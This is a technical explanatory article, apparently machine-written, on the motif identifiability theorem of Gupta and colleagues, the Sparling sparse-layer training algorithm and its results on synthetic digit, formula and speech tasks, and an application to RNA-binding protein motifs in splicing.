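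*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a model conveys information through the features it leaves out. It studies explanation methods in which a selector chooses a few features of the input and a predictor receives only those. When the labels are free of noise and there are no more classes than features, the selector can reveal the class by keeping at most one feature per input, such as the third pixel for every image of class three. The predictor can then identify the class from the pixel's position, whatever its value. Someone reading the explanation would wrongly take that pixel to be the evidence for the class.

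Such a selector has to process the whole image before it selects anything. A local detector can't do this, but it can still use a mark's exact position as a code.

Under the assumptions of Gupta and colleagues, the image and the label are linked only through the layout. Once we know the layout from the true map g*, including which areas are empty, the exact pattern of noise in an empty area gives no further information about the label. But a user has only the learned map ĝ, which may miss a digit. The area around that digit may then be empty in ĝ and have no effect on the network's prediction, even though the correct answer depends on it.

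## The motif identifiability theorem and its proof

A user can't check directly whether ĝ has missed a digit, but can measure the end-to-end error. The central theorem of Gupta and colleagues shows that if the final labels are almost always right, the detector can't be making many mistakes about motifs. In the first version of the paper, from February 2023, they listed a training algorithm and its evaluation as their main contribution, and the theorem came later.

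### What the theorem states

Suppose the data satisfy Non-Overlapping, Motif-Sufficiency and α-Motif-Necessity. In other words, motifs keep their distance, their windows are independent once the layout is fixed, and every kind of motif affects the label often enough. Let ĝ be any local detector of radius r whose density equals the true density, and let ĥ be any function at all. Then for every ε > 0,

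if the end-to-end error of ĥ ∘ ĝ is below ε, the motif error of ĝ is below kε.

For the end-to-end error, a sequence with one wrong digit counts as fully wrong. The factor k depends on the task and not on the learner:

k = 16 · #max² · |p₂| · n(n − 1) / (#* · α²).

Here #* is the average number of motifs per input, #max is the average number for the most common kind of motif, |p₂| is the number of positions in a motif cell, and n is the number of kinds of motif.

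If a detector never causes a wrong label, its motif error must be zero, which is identifiability in the usual sense. The theorem also covers detectors that are only nearly right, whereas Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem for learned dictionaries requires the learner to reproduce every sample exactly. The motif theorem assumes labels without noise, but Gupta and colleagues note that one could allow random label errors by subtracting the error that no model can avoid.

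### How motif error works

Motif error has to ignore the harmless changes, namely the order of the channels and small shifts of position. One computes it as follows.

1. Assign each learned channel to one kind of true motif. Several learned channels may share a kind, but a single channel can't stand for two kinds.
2. Count the true motifs whose cell contains exactly one mark, with that mark in a channel assigned to the right kind.
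3. Average this count over the data and divide it by the average number of true motifs or of predicted marks, whichever is larger. Subtract the result from 1.
4. Repeat for every possible assignment of channels and keep the lowest error.

Suppose an image has five digits and the detector makes five marks. Three digits have one correct mark each, one has two marks in the right channel, and one has none. The detector has found four of the five digits, but the motif error is 1 − 3/5 = 40% because a duplicate counts as much as a miss.

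In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues instead use three measures. The false positive error is the share of marks that lie outside every true cell. The false negative error is the share of true motifs with no mark in their cell. The confusion error is the share of marked motifs whose strongest mark is in the wrong channel, after the best assignment of channels. In the example, the three errors are 0%, 20% and 0%.

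The three measures ignore duplicates, but they still limit the motif error of a detector with the true density. Its motif error is at most the confusion error plus twice the false negative error. The example reaches this limit, at 0% + 2 × 20% = 40%. Conversely, if the detector's motif error is ε, its false positive and false negative errors are at most ε and its confusion error is at most 2ε.

### Every surplus mark requires a miss

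The proof establishes the contrapositive, that if the motif error is at least kε, then the end-to-end error is at least ε.

It begins by counting. Let M be the average number of true motifs per image with no mark in their cell, S the number with exactly one, and D the number with two or more. Let F be the average number of marks outside all cells. Every true motif is in one of the first three groups, so

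M + S + D = #*.

The detector makes at least F + S + 2D marks. Because its density is the true density, it makes #* marks on average, so

F + S + 2D ≤ #*.

Subtracting the equation from the inequality gives F + D ≤ M, so false marks and duplicates together cannot outnumber misses. A detector can therefore make false or duplicate marks only if it leaves some motifs unmarked.

This step needs only an upper limit on the density, so it also works for a detector with fewer marks than the true map. The argument fails with twice as many marks. On DigitCircle, the learner could then mark every digit and still have 4.5 marks per image left for something else.

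Gupta and colleagues describe this step as pure counting that uses none of their assumptions about the data, but it requires the cells to be disjoint. If two cells overlapped, one mark in the overlap would cover both digits, and the detector could put the spare mark in the background without missing a digit.

Now suppose that misses are rare for every kind of motif. Duplicates and false marks are then rare too, so nearly every motif has exactly one mark. If the motif error is still high, many of these marks must be in the wrong channel, and some learned channel must regularly mark two different kinds of motif.

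The proof uses two thresholds to make this precise:

β₂ = #* · kε / (2n(n − 1)) and β₁ = α · β₂ / (4 · #max · |p₂|).

Either the detector misses some kind of motif at least β₁ times per image, or a single channel marks each of two kinds at least β₂ times per image. In DigitCircle, a motif error of 10% means 0.45 faulty digits per image. It follows that the detector misses some digit at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ times per image, or that one channel marks each of two digits at least 0.0025 times per image. These thresholds are far below 0.45 partly because the mistakes could be spread over all 90 combinations of a learned channel and a wrong digit.

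### The same error rate for every three

A miss affects the label only in some images, so counting misses is not enough. If ĝ had access to the whole image, it could skip the three whenever there is also a two, and shift the two's mark so that ĥ could recover where the three belongs. It would then miss many threes, but the predicted sequences would still be correct.

Locality and the assumptions about the data prevent this. The outputs in a digit's cell depend only on the 49×49 pixels around it, which by Non-Overlapping include no part of another digit. By Motif-Sufficiency, the window of a three is statistically the same in every image and at every position, as is the background around it. The detector's marks in a three's cell therefore follow the same probability distribution for every three in the data.

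If the detector misses threes M₃ times per image, and there are #₃ threes per image, then it misses each three with probability M₃/#₃, whichever other digits are present. For the DigitCircle threshold, this is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷/0.45, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Some threes are harder to recognise than others because their strokes or the noise around them differ, but a three is equally likely to be difficult whether or not it is essential to the label.

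Gupta and colleagues think a weaker form of Non-Overlapping would probably be enough if one also assumed that recognising a motif requires pixels from all over its footprint, rather than a single pixel in the corner. They leave this to future work.

### Two images with the same map

Suppose that a layout with a three and the same layout without it both occur in the data and have different labels. Take an image of each, identical except inside the three's footprint. The detector's outputs for the two images can differ only in the three's cell. If the detector leaves that cell blank in both images, it produces the same map for both. Since ĥ receives only the map, it gives both images the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them.

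This holds for any ĥ, so the theorem needs no assumptions about the second network. The network could have any number of layers, or even be a lookup table.

Let κ be the probability that the detector leaves the cell blank when the three is present. When the three is absent, the cell contains only background, and the detector must leave enough background blank to stay within its density. According to the proof, the error probabilities for the two layouts add up to at least κ.

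Statisticians use the same idea, called the two-point method, to show that some quantities are impossible to estimate accurately. Its central condition is that the losses under the two hypotheses add up to at least some positive amount for every possible answer (Han, 2021, *Lecture 7*). Here the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Because the two layouts have different labels, every answer is wrong for at least one of them, so the losses add up to at least 1.

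One such pair says little about the average error, so the proof adds up many pairs, using the flow from α-Motif-Necessity. Let w(m₁, m₂) be the flow from layout m₁ to layout m₂, and let e(m) be the probability of a wrong label for layout m. Each pair satisfies e(m₁) + e(m₂) ≥ κ and the total flow is at least α, so

Σ w(m₁, m₂) · (e(m₁) + e(m₂)) ≥ ακ.

A layout sends out at most its own probability. The terms with e(m₁) therefore add up to no more than the average error over all images. A layout also receives at most its own probability, so the same is true of the terms with e(m₂). Twice the end-to-end error is thus at least ακ, and

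end-to-end error ≥ ακ/2.

### A toy case

The smallest example has one kind of motif. An image is either blank or contains one motif, each with probability ½, and the label indicates whether it has a motif. Deleting the motif always changes the label. The blank layout can receive the full probability of ½ from the images with a motif, so α = ½.

Suppose the detector misses the motif with probability κ and never marks a blank image. An empty map then usually comes from a blank image, so the best ĥ labels every empty map "blank". This ĥ is wrong exactly when the image contains a motif and the detector misses it, which happens with probability κ/2.

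The general theory of testing gives the same figure. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 15*, the lowest possible error when choosing between two equally likely hypotheses is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses assign to any event. The map is always empty for a blank image and is empty with probability κ for an image with a motif, so TV = 1 − κ and the lowest error is κ/2.

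The lemma guarantees only ακ/2 = κ/4. This is too small by a factor of 2 because the proof bounds each of the two sums by the average error over all images. In this example, one sum includes only images with a motif and the other only blank images, so the two sums add up to the average error, not twice it.

The theorem also requires the detector to match the true density of half a mark per image. Because the detector misses κ/2 motifs per image, it has to place κ/2 marks elsewhere. Marks on blank images would cause more wrong labels, but second marks on motifs it has already found would not. If κ is at most ½, the detector can leave a fraction κ of the motifs unmarked and mark another fraction κ twice. Its motif error is then 2κ, four times the end-to-end error.

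### When one channel marks both threes and sevens

Confusion between two kinds of motif is harder to handle, because a mark's position can also carry information. Suppose the same channel marks both threes and sevens, but usually marks threes on the left of the digit and sevens on the right. A three and a seven in the same place would then give different maps, and ĥ might distinguish them.

The proof therefore compares digits in slightly different places. A cell has |p₂| positions, so if the channel marks a three with probability κ, it must mark some particular offset from the digit's centre with probability at least κ/|p₂|. The same is true for sevens, perhaps with a different offset. The proof places the two digits so that these marks fall on the same position. Both layouts have to be plausible, which is why α-Motif-Necessity includes changes that both replace a digit and move it.

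The marks now agree, but the digits cover slightly different pixels, so different parts of the background are visible around them. A false mark in the background could reveal which digit is present. The lemma therefore has a weaker conclusion: the probability that an image has a wrong label or at least one false mark is at least

ακ/(2|p₂|).

Subtracting the rate of false marks gives a bound on wrong labels alone. The counting step showed that false marks are rare if misses are rare. The threshold for misses, β₁, has to be much lower than the threshold for confusion, β₂, because even a small number of misses would allow enough false marks to make the lemma useless.

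With both cases covered, a motif error of at least kε always leads to an end-to-end error of at least ε, which proves the theorem.

### How large k is for DigitCircle

In DigitCircle, #max = 0.45, |p₂| = 1,089, n = 10 and #* = 4.5. With α = 0.25, the value Gupta and colleagues say they can exceed,

k = 16 × 0.45² × 1,089 × 90 / (4.5 × 0.25²) ≈ 1.13 million.

The theorem guarantees a motif error below 10% only if the end-to-end error is below 0.1/k ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁸, or about one wrong sequence in 11 million images. Because the motif error can never exceed 1, the bound gives no information unless the end-to-end error is below about one in 1.1 million. The trained DigitCircle networks have an average end-to-end error of about 0.7%, even when partly correct sequences get partial credit. The bound therefore doesn't imply the low motif errors that Gupta and colleagues measured, which are separate evidence.

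Gupta and colleagues point out that anyone with a test set can check whether the end-to-end error is low. This is true in principle, but the model would have to classify about 34 million test images without a mistake for us to be 95% confident that its error is below 9 × 10⁻⁸. A program could generate that many images for DigitCircle, but nobody has that many labelled examples for most real tasks.

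An α of 0.25 is also too high for the large moves in the full definition. Because k is proportional to 1/α², lowering α to 0.05 would make k 25 times larger.

For ordinary mistakes, k is far too pessimistic. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the threes and makes no other mistakes that affect the label. Threes appear in 45% of images, so roughly 0.4% of the sequences would be wrong, unless ĥ can guess the missing digit from a gap in the ring. The motif error would be 0.1%, or 0.2% if the detector uses the marks it saved as duplicates. The motif error is lower than the end-to-end error here because a single missing digit makes the whole sequence wrong.

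Much of k comes from the factor |p₂|, which allows for a very strange detector that spreads its marks for the same kind of digit over all 1,089 positions of the cell. If a detector always marked each kind of digit at one fixed offset, the same argument would work without this factor, and k would be about 1,000. The proof also uses only the most common offset for each digit and leaves out all other pairs of positions that could cause confusion. A sharper proof might give a much smaller constant, but neither the theorem nor the experiments show how small it could be.

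### Loose ends in the appendix

The published proof contains a slip in the confusion case. The counting step shows that there are at most nβ₁ false marks per image, but the final calculation uses β₁. The proof subtracts β₁ from 2β₁, the lemma's rate for images with a wrong label or a false mark, and gets β₁. With the correct bound, the difference is 2β₁ − nβ₁, which is zero or negative once n is 2 or more.

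Dividing β₁ by n repairs this calculation. False marks are then rare enough, but the bound for missed motifs becomes weaker, and k has to grow by a factor of n. For DigitCircle, k rises to 11.3 million, and a motif error below 10% requires an end-to-end error below 9 × 10⁻⁹. Choosing β₁ and β₂ separately, so that neither case has slack, reduces k to about 2.9 million. The mistake therefore changes the constant, but the theorem still holds.

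The exact constant also fails when there is only one kind of motif. With n = 1, the factor n(n − 1) is zero, so β₂ involves a division by zero and k is zero. Taken literally, the theorem would then require a motif error below zero. The main text avoids this problem because it gives only the order of magnitude of k, with n² in place of n(n − 1).

The case with only one kind of motif is the easiest, because there is no other kind to confuse it with. Every mistake is then a miss or a duplicate, and duplicates cannot outnumber misses, so the detector's probability of missing a motif is at least half its motif error. Putting this into the lemma for missed motifs suggests a constant of 4/α. In the toy case this is 8, while the actual ratio is 4.

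A less obvious gap concerns the background. The proof compares images that agree outside the 49×49 area around a digit, and assumes that the pixels these images share determine all marks outside the digit's cell. But an output 17 pixels from the digit's centre, just outside the cell, depends on pixels 9 to 25 pixels from that centre, most of which lie inside the 49×49 area. One could compare images that also agree on this ring of background, but the chance of missing the digit might then depend on the ring. A complete proof would need an extra argument, which the density limit may well supply, since a detector that responded to patterns in the background would also respond in many places without a digit.

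### What the theorem identifies

The theorem identifies the detector's behaviour, meaning which marks it makes for which inputs. Two detectors with the true density and no end-to-end error must both mark every motif in the data exactly once, though perhaps in different channels and at different positions within the cell. These positions can be up to 16 pixels from the digit's centre in each direction, so the theorem doesn't guarantee precise localisation. It also doesn't establish what each channel represents, so someone still has to look at the marked windows to find out that, for example, the third channel means "six".

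The theorem doesn't identify the network's parameters. Swapping two hidden channels, along with the weights into and out of them, changes the parameters but not the output, and a network with a different architecture could compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately. Earlier results that do recover parameters restrict the architecture, for example to networks with a single hidden layer, whereas this theorem allows any local function.

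The theorem also does not identify the second map on every possible input. A low end-to-end error means that ĥ gives the right label for nearly all maps that ĝ produces from the data. For a map that never occurs, such as one with two threes, ĥ could return anything.

The theorem assumes a detector that outputs binary maps, but a trained detector produces activations of different sizes. Gupta and colleagues say that one has to convert these to zeros and ones before applying the theorem. The relevant end-to-end error is then that of a second network that receives only the binary map. If ĥ used the sizes of the activations, this error could be much higher than the one measured in training.

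Finally, the theorem gives no method for finding a good detector. It applies to any detector that has the true density and a sufficiently low end-to-end error, but training might never reach one. Gradient descent could get stuck at a map that is sparse enough but gives the wrong labels, and the true density isn't known in advance. Some earlier results are stronger in this respect. For example, Zhong and colleagues (2017) proved that the training loss of a network with one hidden layer is bowl-shaped near the true parameters, which makes it plausible that an algorithm can find the minimum. For arbitrary local detectors, experiments have to test whether training succeeds.

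## Training with extreme sparsity: digits, formulas and speech

Gupta and colleagues train their detectors with an algorithm they call Sparling. One layer holds the feature map to a chosen density, and a schedule lowers that density in small steps during training. They tested the algorithm on DigitCircle and on two harder tasks, reading typeset formulas and transcribing spoken digits. They trained only on the final labels, but because they had generated the data, they knew the true motifs and could check the detector's output against them.

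### A threshold set by the data

The sparse layer is the last step of the detector ĝ. It subtracts a threshold t from each value z and replaces negative results with zero:

output = ReLU(z − t).

Each channel has its own threshold, which is the same at every position. Gradient descent does not change it. Instead, the algorithm finds the value q that only a fraction δ of the channel's current values exceed, where δ is the target density, and moves the threshold a tenth of the way towards it:

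new t = 0.9 · old t + 0.1 · q.

A DigitCircle batch has ten images, so each channel contains 100,000 values. At a target density of 0.005%, only five of them should stay above the threshold. Five values give a noisy estimate of q, so the algorithm pools batches until each channel should have about ten such values.

Unlike an L1 penalty, this threshold is not something the network can evade by rescaling. If the network doubles every value in a channel, q doubles too, and once the threshold has adjusted, the same activations are kept.

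A ReLU passes no gradient back through a value it has set to zero. At the final density, about 19,999 of every 20,000 values are zero, so training gets almost no direct information about how to change them. Gupta and colleagues therefore put batch normalisation before the threshold. Its mean and standard deviation depend on every value in the channel, so each surviving activation depends slightly on all the others, and some gradient reaches the zeroed values too. In the first version of the paper, Gupta and colleagues say they believe this is why the step helps. They didn't test the explanation, but the step is clearly necessary, because without it the best of nine DigitCircle runs had an end-to-end error of 71%.

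### Lowering the density in steps

Training starts at a higher density. After every 200,000 training images, the algorithm measures accuracy on separate validation images, counting a sequence as right only if every symbol is right. If the accuracy is above a threshold, the algorithm cuts δ by a quarter and resets the threshold to that accuracy. The threshold starts at 100% and falls by two percentage points between checks.

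Suppose the bar has fallen to 90% and the network scores 91%. The algorithm cuts the density and moves the bar to 91%. At the next check the bar is at 89%, but the cut has reduced the accuracy to 85%, so the density stays the same. One check later the bar is at 87% and the network has recovered to 88%, so the algorithm cuts the density again. Going from a density of 1% to 0.005% takes 19 cuts. Because the bar keeps falling between cuts, the algorithm will eventually make the next cut even if the accuracy has stopped improving.

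Training fails if it starts at the final density. When Gupta and colleagues tried this on DigitCircle, the end-to-end error settled at 68%, and starting one cut earlier gave 71%. An untrained detector's few strongest responses have no particular connection to digits, so ĥ learns almost nothing from them, and the gradient contains little information about where the detector should have responded instead. At a higher density, the map contains enough information for the two networks to solve the task before the density is cut.

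Raising the threshold later removes the wrong activations and keeps the right ones because it removes weak activations first, and these are more likely to be wrong even before the threshold is raised. In the first version of the paper, at an information bound of about 0.1 bits per pixel (roughly 60 activations per DigitCircle image), most activations were still false positives, but the strongest activation on each digit was already in the right channel much more often than chance would predict.

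### Three tasks

For DigitCircle, ĝ is the eight-layer network with a 17×17 footprint, and its map has one channel for each of the ten digits. The second network, ĥ, is far less restricted. It shrinks the map by max pooling, processes the rows with a recurrent network, and passes the result to a transformer that outputs the sequence. A program generates the training images. One training run takes about four hours on a single graphics card.

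In LaTeX-OCR, the input is a noisy image of an algebraic expression, and the label is the LaTeX code that typesets it. The symbols vary in size and rendering, and the code depends on their arrangement in a more complicated way than a DigitCircle sequence does. The map has 32 channels and the footprint is 65×65 pixels, though 33×33 gave similar results. Each run took about 14 days.

In AudioMNISTSequence, the input is a noisy recording of five to ten spoken digits, and the label is the sequence. The detector has a footprint 33 time steps wide and processes a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. The voices come from AudioMNIST, a collection of digits spoken by 60 people. Gupta and colleagues used speakers 1 to 51 for training and validation and kept speakers 52 to 60 for the test, so a detector that had only memorised recordings would fail on the new voices.

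### Results over nine runs

The team trained nine networks per task with different random seeds and tested each on 10,000 new examples. End-to-end error is the edit distance between the predicted and true sequences, divided by the length of the longer one. Reading 072634 as 07234 gives an error of 1/6 because one digit is missing. The motif measures are the false positive error (marks away from any motif), the false negative error (motifs without a mark) and the confusion error (marked motifs whose strongest mark is in the wrong channel).

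On DigitCircle, the motif errors averaged 1.48% for false positives, 0.42% for false negatives and 1.16% for confusion, while the end-to-end error averaged 0.74%. The motif errors are far lower than the theorem could guarantee at that end-to-end error.

In the first version of the paper, the false positive and confusion errors were below 1% in all but one of the nine runs. The 95% confidence interval for the average confusion error, 0.03% to 3.39%, suggests that that run had a confusion error of about 10% and the others had almost none. An error of that size could arise if the network assigned one of the ten digits to the wrong channel.

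A user without motif labels might still be able to spot such a run. Among the nine DigitCircle networks, those with lower end-to-end error tended to have lower confusion error, so Gupta and colleagues suggest training several networks and keeping the one with the best validation score. This would not help with false positives, which showed no relationship with end-to-end error.

The error measurement also depends on how close a mark must be to a digit. The published paper's rule accepts a mark anywhere in the motif cell. On DigitCircle, the cells of 4.5 digits could cover up to 49% of the image, so up to almost half of random marks would not count as false positives. The first version accepted only marks inside the smallest rectangle around the digit, and it reports the same 98.84% success in identifying digits. The measured errors therefore probably come from the stricter rule, which makes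 the result more impressive.

On the other two tasks, the average motif errors were also below 10%, except for false negatives on LaTeX-OCR. On AudioMNISTSequence, no mark fell outside a spoken digit, even with the new speakers. Gupta and colleagues summarise the results as over 90% localisation accuracy on all three tasks, which is fair except for the symbols that the LaTeX-OCR networks left unmarked.

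### The missing fraction bars

The LaTeX-OCR network that the team examined in detail never marked fraction bars, and it marked parentheses only some of the time. Networks from other runs also marked plus signs inconsistently. These networks could still produce the right code because they could predict the missing symbols from the other symbols and their positions. For instance, if one expression is directly above another, there must be a bar between them.

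The theory predicts this failure, because fraction bars violate α-Motif-Necessity. Deleting one leaves a numerator above a denominator with no bar between them, which never occurs in the data, so the labels don't train the detector to mark the bar. The failure supports the explanation of why the method works elsewhere, but it would be a problem in practice, because someone who didn't already know about fraction bars would see a clean map, a low end-to-end error and no sign that a kind of symbol was missing.

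### Penalties instead of a threshold

Gupta and colleagues kept the DigitCircle architecture and replaced the sparse layer's threshold with an L1 penalty of strength λ. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Density | False negatives | Confusion | End-to-end error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 37 | 0.00 | 50.34 | 0.68 |
| L1, λ = 1 | 4.6 | 0.00 | 47.84 | 2.85 |
| L1, λ = 2 | 0.021 | 58.09 | 45.65 | 70.31 |
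| L1, λ = 5 | 0.031 | 73.12 | 50.85 | 75.00 |
| L1, λ = 10 | 0.028 | 84.51 | 33.82 | 73.20 |
| Sparling | 0.005 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 0.74 |

The most informative comparison is with the λ = 0.1 network, which has the same local detector architecture as Sparling and a slightly lower end-to-end error. But its strongest activation on a digit is in the wrong channel half the time. So a network with a local detector can give almost perfect answers without having one channel per digit. The 37,000 activations per image give ĥ plenty of other information.

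Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, the density falls by a factor of about 200 and the network stops solving the task. None of the five penalties gave both a sparse map and correct sequences.

The paper also gives false positive errors of 91% to 99.99% for the L1 networks, but these are probably not comparable with Sparling's 1.48%. All five are within 0.3 percentage points of the result of counting every activation as false except the strongest one on each digit. If only activations away from the digits had been counted as false, the densest network would have had 37,000 activations per image but only about one on each digit, which is hard to believe. Counting duplicates as false would raise Sparling's figure to nearly 10%, because its density was 1.1 times the true one and most of the surplus marks were duplicates. The share of L1 activations that fell away from the digits may therefore be lower than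 reported. The confusion errors do not have this problem.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of Sparling's advantage comes from the threshold and how much from the gradual schedule. Without the schedule, Sparling fails with errors of 68% to 71%, much like the L1 networks with strong penalties. A fairer test would increase the L1 penalty gradually as well.

The other baseline was a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A sigmoid function maps each activation to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty compares the average of these values with a target of 0.005%, and the layer sets every value below 0.5 to zero. The density never fell below 0.1%, even with a penalty weight of 100,000 and three million training steps. The average evidently stayed above the target, because if 0.1% of the values are above 0.5, the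 average of all values must be at least 0.05%, ten times the target.

A single threshold for all channels lets some of them represent several digits, but it has a clear advantage in avoiding false positives, with an error below 0.012% in every run in the first version of the paper. With separate thresholds, every channel has to produce its quota of marks, so once a channel has marked all its digits, the extra marks can fall on the same digit again or in the background.

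### The price of a sparse map

As the density falls during a run, false positives and confusion decrease, while false negatives and end-to-end error increase. The best density for identifying motifs therefore differs from the best one for predicting labels. Confusion is often much higher even at two or three times the final density. On DigitCircle, that is 10 to 15 marks per image, which is extremely sparse by the standards of most other methods.

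Sparling networks consequently tend to make more end-to-end errors than the same architecture without the sparse layer. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues froze the trained detector, removed the bottleneck and trained ĥ further. The resulting networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, or slightly worse. The detector had therefore learned good enough features, and most of the extra errors came from having to decide at each position whether to make a mark. Without the bottleneck, however, the prediction can depend on values that the threshold would have set to zero, so the marks no longer fully explain the prediction.

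### The gap to direct supervision

To test how much worse a model does when it learns motifs without motif labels, Gupta and colleagues made datasets of single motifs, trained a classifier directly on them, and tested the classifier and Sparling on the same data.

| Task | Sparling error | Direct training error |
|---|---|---|
| DigitCircle | 1.24% | 0.01% |
| LaTeX-OCR | 6.55% | 0.12% |
| LaTeX-OCR without plus signs and parentheses | 2.96% | 0.10% |
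| AudioMNISTSequence, training speakers | 5.41% | 0.61% |
| AudioMNISTSequence, new speakers | 8.01% | 4.28% |

The first three rows favor direct training because the test motifs come from the same set as the training motifs. The last row is a fairer comparison, and in it Sparling makes a little less than twice as many errors as direct training. Moving to new speakers raises the error of direct training by 3.7 percentage points and Sparling's by 2.6, so learning from sequences alone did not make the detector more dependent on familiar voices. Direct training is still the better choice when motifs can be labeled. Sparling is useful when labeling them isn't feasible or the motifs aren't known in advance.

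### What the user has to know in advance

In those cases, some of the settings that worked here would be hard to choose. Gupta and colleagues gave the DigitCircle map ten channels because there are ten digits, and they evaluated it at 1.1 times the true density, which they could calculate from the way they generated the images. A user with an unfamiliar dataset would know neither number. Confusion rises so quickly above the right density that a guess three times too high could spoil the map without harming the predictions.

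The end-to-end error may help a user choose the density, since Sparling produces a series of networks with decreasing density. On DigitCircle, one more cut from 1.1 times the true density would leave an average of 3.7 marks per image for 4.5 digits, so at least 0.8 digits would have no mark and the error should rise sharply. A user could look for such a rise and choose the last density before it. This would be less reliable if some motifs are rare or only occasionally matter for the label, because the error would then rise gradually.

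Another built-in assumption is that every channel has the same density. Spare channels can help when some motifs are more common than others, because a common motif can then occupy several channels. On LaTeX-OCR, for example, the 32 channels outnumbered the kinds of symbol, and some symbols were spread over several channels. Spare channels do not help with a motif that is much rarer than the quota for a single channel.

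All three tasks are also synthetic. Even in AudioMNISTSequence, where the voices are real, a program joined separately recorded digits, so neighbouring digits do not run together as they do in natural speech. The programs also made the labels depend only on a small set of repeated local patterns. Real data need not have this property, and when Gupta and colleagues applied Sparling to RNA splicing, it found the motifs much less reliably.

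## RNA splicing: binding sites that overlap

Gupta and colleagues took the idea for their motif theorem from a problem in RNA splicing. To use a gene, a cell first copies its DNA into RNA. The copy contains stretches called introns, ten or more on average in mammals. In splicing, the cell cuts out the introns and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. The cutting machinery recognises a short sequence at each end of an intron, about 9 nucleotides (the letters of RNA) at the start and 23 at the end. But many stretches of RNA resemble these splice sites and are never cut. Where the RNA is cut also depends on proteins that attach nearby and promote or inhibit cutting.

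Locality is plausible because each protein binds to a short stretch of RNA. Sparsity is plausible because a cell has a limited supply of each protein, so most possible binding sites are empty. The bound proteins correspond to the digits in DigitCircle, and the splice sites correspond to the final sequence. Biologists know where the splice sites are, but have only rough models of where the proteins bind.

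### Adjusting the measured motifs

Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2024) started from those rough models in *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model*. Other researchers had mixed purified proteins with RNA in the laboratory and recorded which sequences stuck to them. These experiments give one to five scoring tables for each of 79 human proteins. The tables are typically 11 nucleotides long and show how much each letter at each position contributes to binding. The team calls them fixed motifs, and its Sparse Adjusted Motif model changes them in four steps.

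1. The fixed motifs score every position in the RNA for every protein.
2. A sparse layer keeps the highest scores, at twice the target density, and sets the rest to zero.
3. A small convolutional network with a footprint of 21 nucleotides computes a correction for every position. The model adds it only where the score is still nonzero.
4. A second sparse layer reduces the result to the target density, 0.18%.

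If the final map can hold 1,000 sites for some protein, all of them must be among the 2,000 that the fixed motif scored highest. This constraint is fairly weak, because the network could in principle discard the top 1,000 and keep the other 1,000. Tests are therefore needed to check whether the adjusted motifs still describe the same proteins.

A separate local model proposes splice sites, keeping about 99% of the real ones while ruling out at least 98% of all positions. A third network, the aggregator, combines the proposed splice sites with the protein map over long distances and makes the final prediction. As in Sparling, training starts at a density of 75% and repeatedly cuts it by a quarter of its current value, 21 times in all.

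The team chose a density of 0.18% to stop the aggregator from reconstructing the RNA sequence and ignoring the proteins. With 79 channels and about 2 bits per nonzero activation, the information bound is 79 × (0.0190 + 0.0018 × 2) ≈ 1.79 bits per nucleotide. A random sequence has 2 bits per nucleotide, so the bound guarantees very little compression. A network trained to reconstruct the sequence from the map got 59% of the nucleotides right, which the team converts to 1.16 bits per nucleotide. The map can therefore carry about half the information in the sequence, whereas the DigitCircle map is limited to 90 bits for 10,000 pixels. Sparsity does much less here to force each mark to have a meaning, so that meaning depends mostly on the fixed motifs.

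### Did the motifs get better?

The training and test genes were those used for SpliceAI, a deep convolutional network that predicts splice sites from up to 10,000 nucleotides of context. The final test covered 730 genes totaling 37 million nucleotides. Accuracy here is the share of real splice sites a model finds when it predicts as many sites as actually exist.

The local splice-site model alone found 26.5% of the splice sites at the starts of introns and 23.5% of those at the ends. Adding the fixed motifs and the aggregator raised accuracy to 67.2%. In a comparison using a faster training procedure, the fixed motifs reached 65.3% and the adjusted ones 78.6%. SpliceAI was more accurate than either, but mutating the predicted protein binding sites affected its output no more than mutating other positions, so its accuracy doesn't seem to depend on those sites.

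The gain of 13 points came from training on splicing itself, not from using a bigger network. The team trained a network with the same 21-nucleotide footprint on the laboratory binding data and then froze it. It predicted that data better than the fixed motifs did, but reached only 64.1% on splicing. The adjusted motifs might describe binding in living cells better, or they might carry other information that helps the aggregator.

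To distinguish these explanations, the team trained an aggregator with the fixed motifs and then gave it the adjusted ones, with all activations set to 0 or 1. This aggregator could not have learned a private code from the adjusted motifs, but its accuracy still rose from about 68% to 71%. This is good evidence that some of the improvement comes from better binding sites, though the gain is only about a quarter of the 13 points. The rest appears only when the aggregator is trained with the adjusted motifs, and the experiment can't show how much of it comes from binding.

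Four other tests used data from outside the splicing task:

- **Laboratory binding.** On the data behind the fixed motifs, the adjusted ones were 0.11 percentage points more accurate on average. They had evidently not drifted away from their proteins.
- **Binding in cells.** An assay called eCLIP locates proteins on RNA in living cells, and 18 of the 79 proteins had suitable data. The team also trained motifs directly on eCLIP to estimate the largest possible improvement. The adjusted motifs achieved about 50% of that improvement in exons and 10% in introns.
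- **Random sequences.** An earlier experiment had inserted random segments between competing splice sites and measured which site the cell used. From segments with and without a fixed-motif site, the team estimated the direction in which each protein pushes splicing. They then compared segments that only the adjusted motif marked with segments that only the fixed motif marked. The expected effect tended to be stronger in the former (p < 0.05 for the starts of introns and p < 0.0001 for the ends).
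- **Removing a protein.** When biologists reduce the amount of one protein in a cell, some exons are included more or less often. The team imitated this by deleting all of that protein's marks from the map. The model predicted the direction and size of the changes better than chance, and the adjusted motifs did better than the fixed ones.

The eCLIP result is the most direct evidence about binding, but the improvement in introns is small, and eCLIP is an imperfect standard. Motifs trained on eCLIP data did worse than the fixed motifs at predicting splicing (50.3% against 56.8%, with 18 proteins), perhaps because they had learned quirks of the assay. The random-sequence test measures effects on splicing, so a motif could pass it by predicting which bound proteins matter rather than where they bind. The team suggests using the model to interpret genetic variants but did not test it on known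 human variants.

The maps can help explain how the model finds a particular exon. For example, the splice sites of exon 54 in the gene *DNAH14* are too weak for the local model to find. The adjusted model finds both, mainly because of sites for the proteins RBM41 and TRA2A inside the exon. With the fixed motifs, the model misses the TRA2A site and therefore the exon. A biologist could test this explanation by mutating the RBM41 and TRA2A sites.

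### Starting without measured motifs

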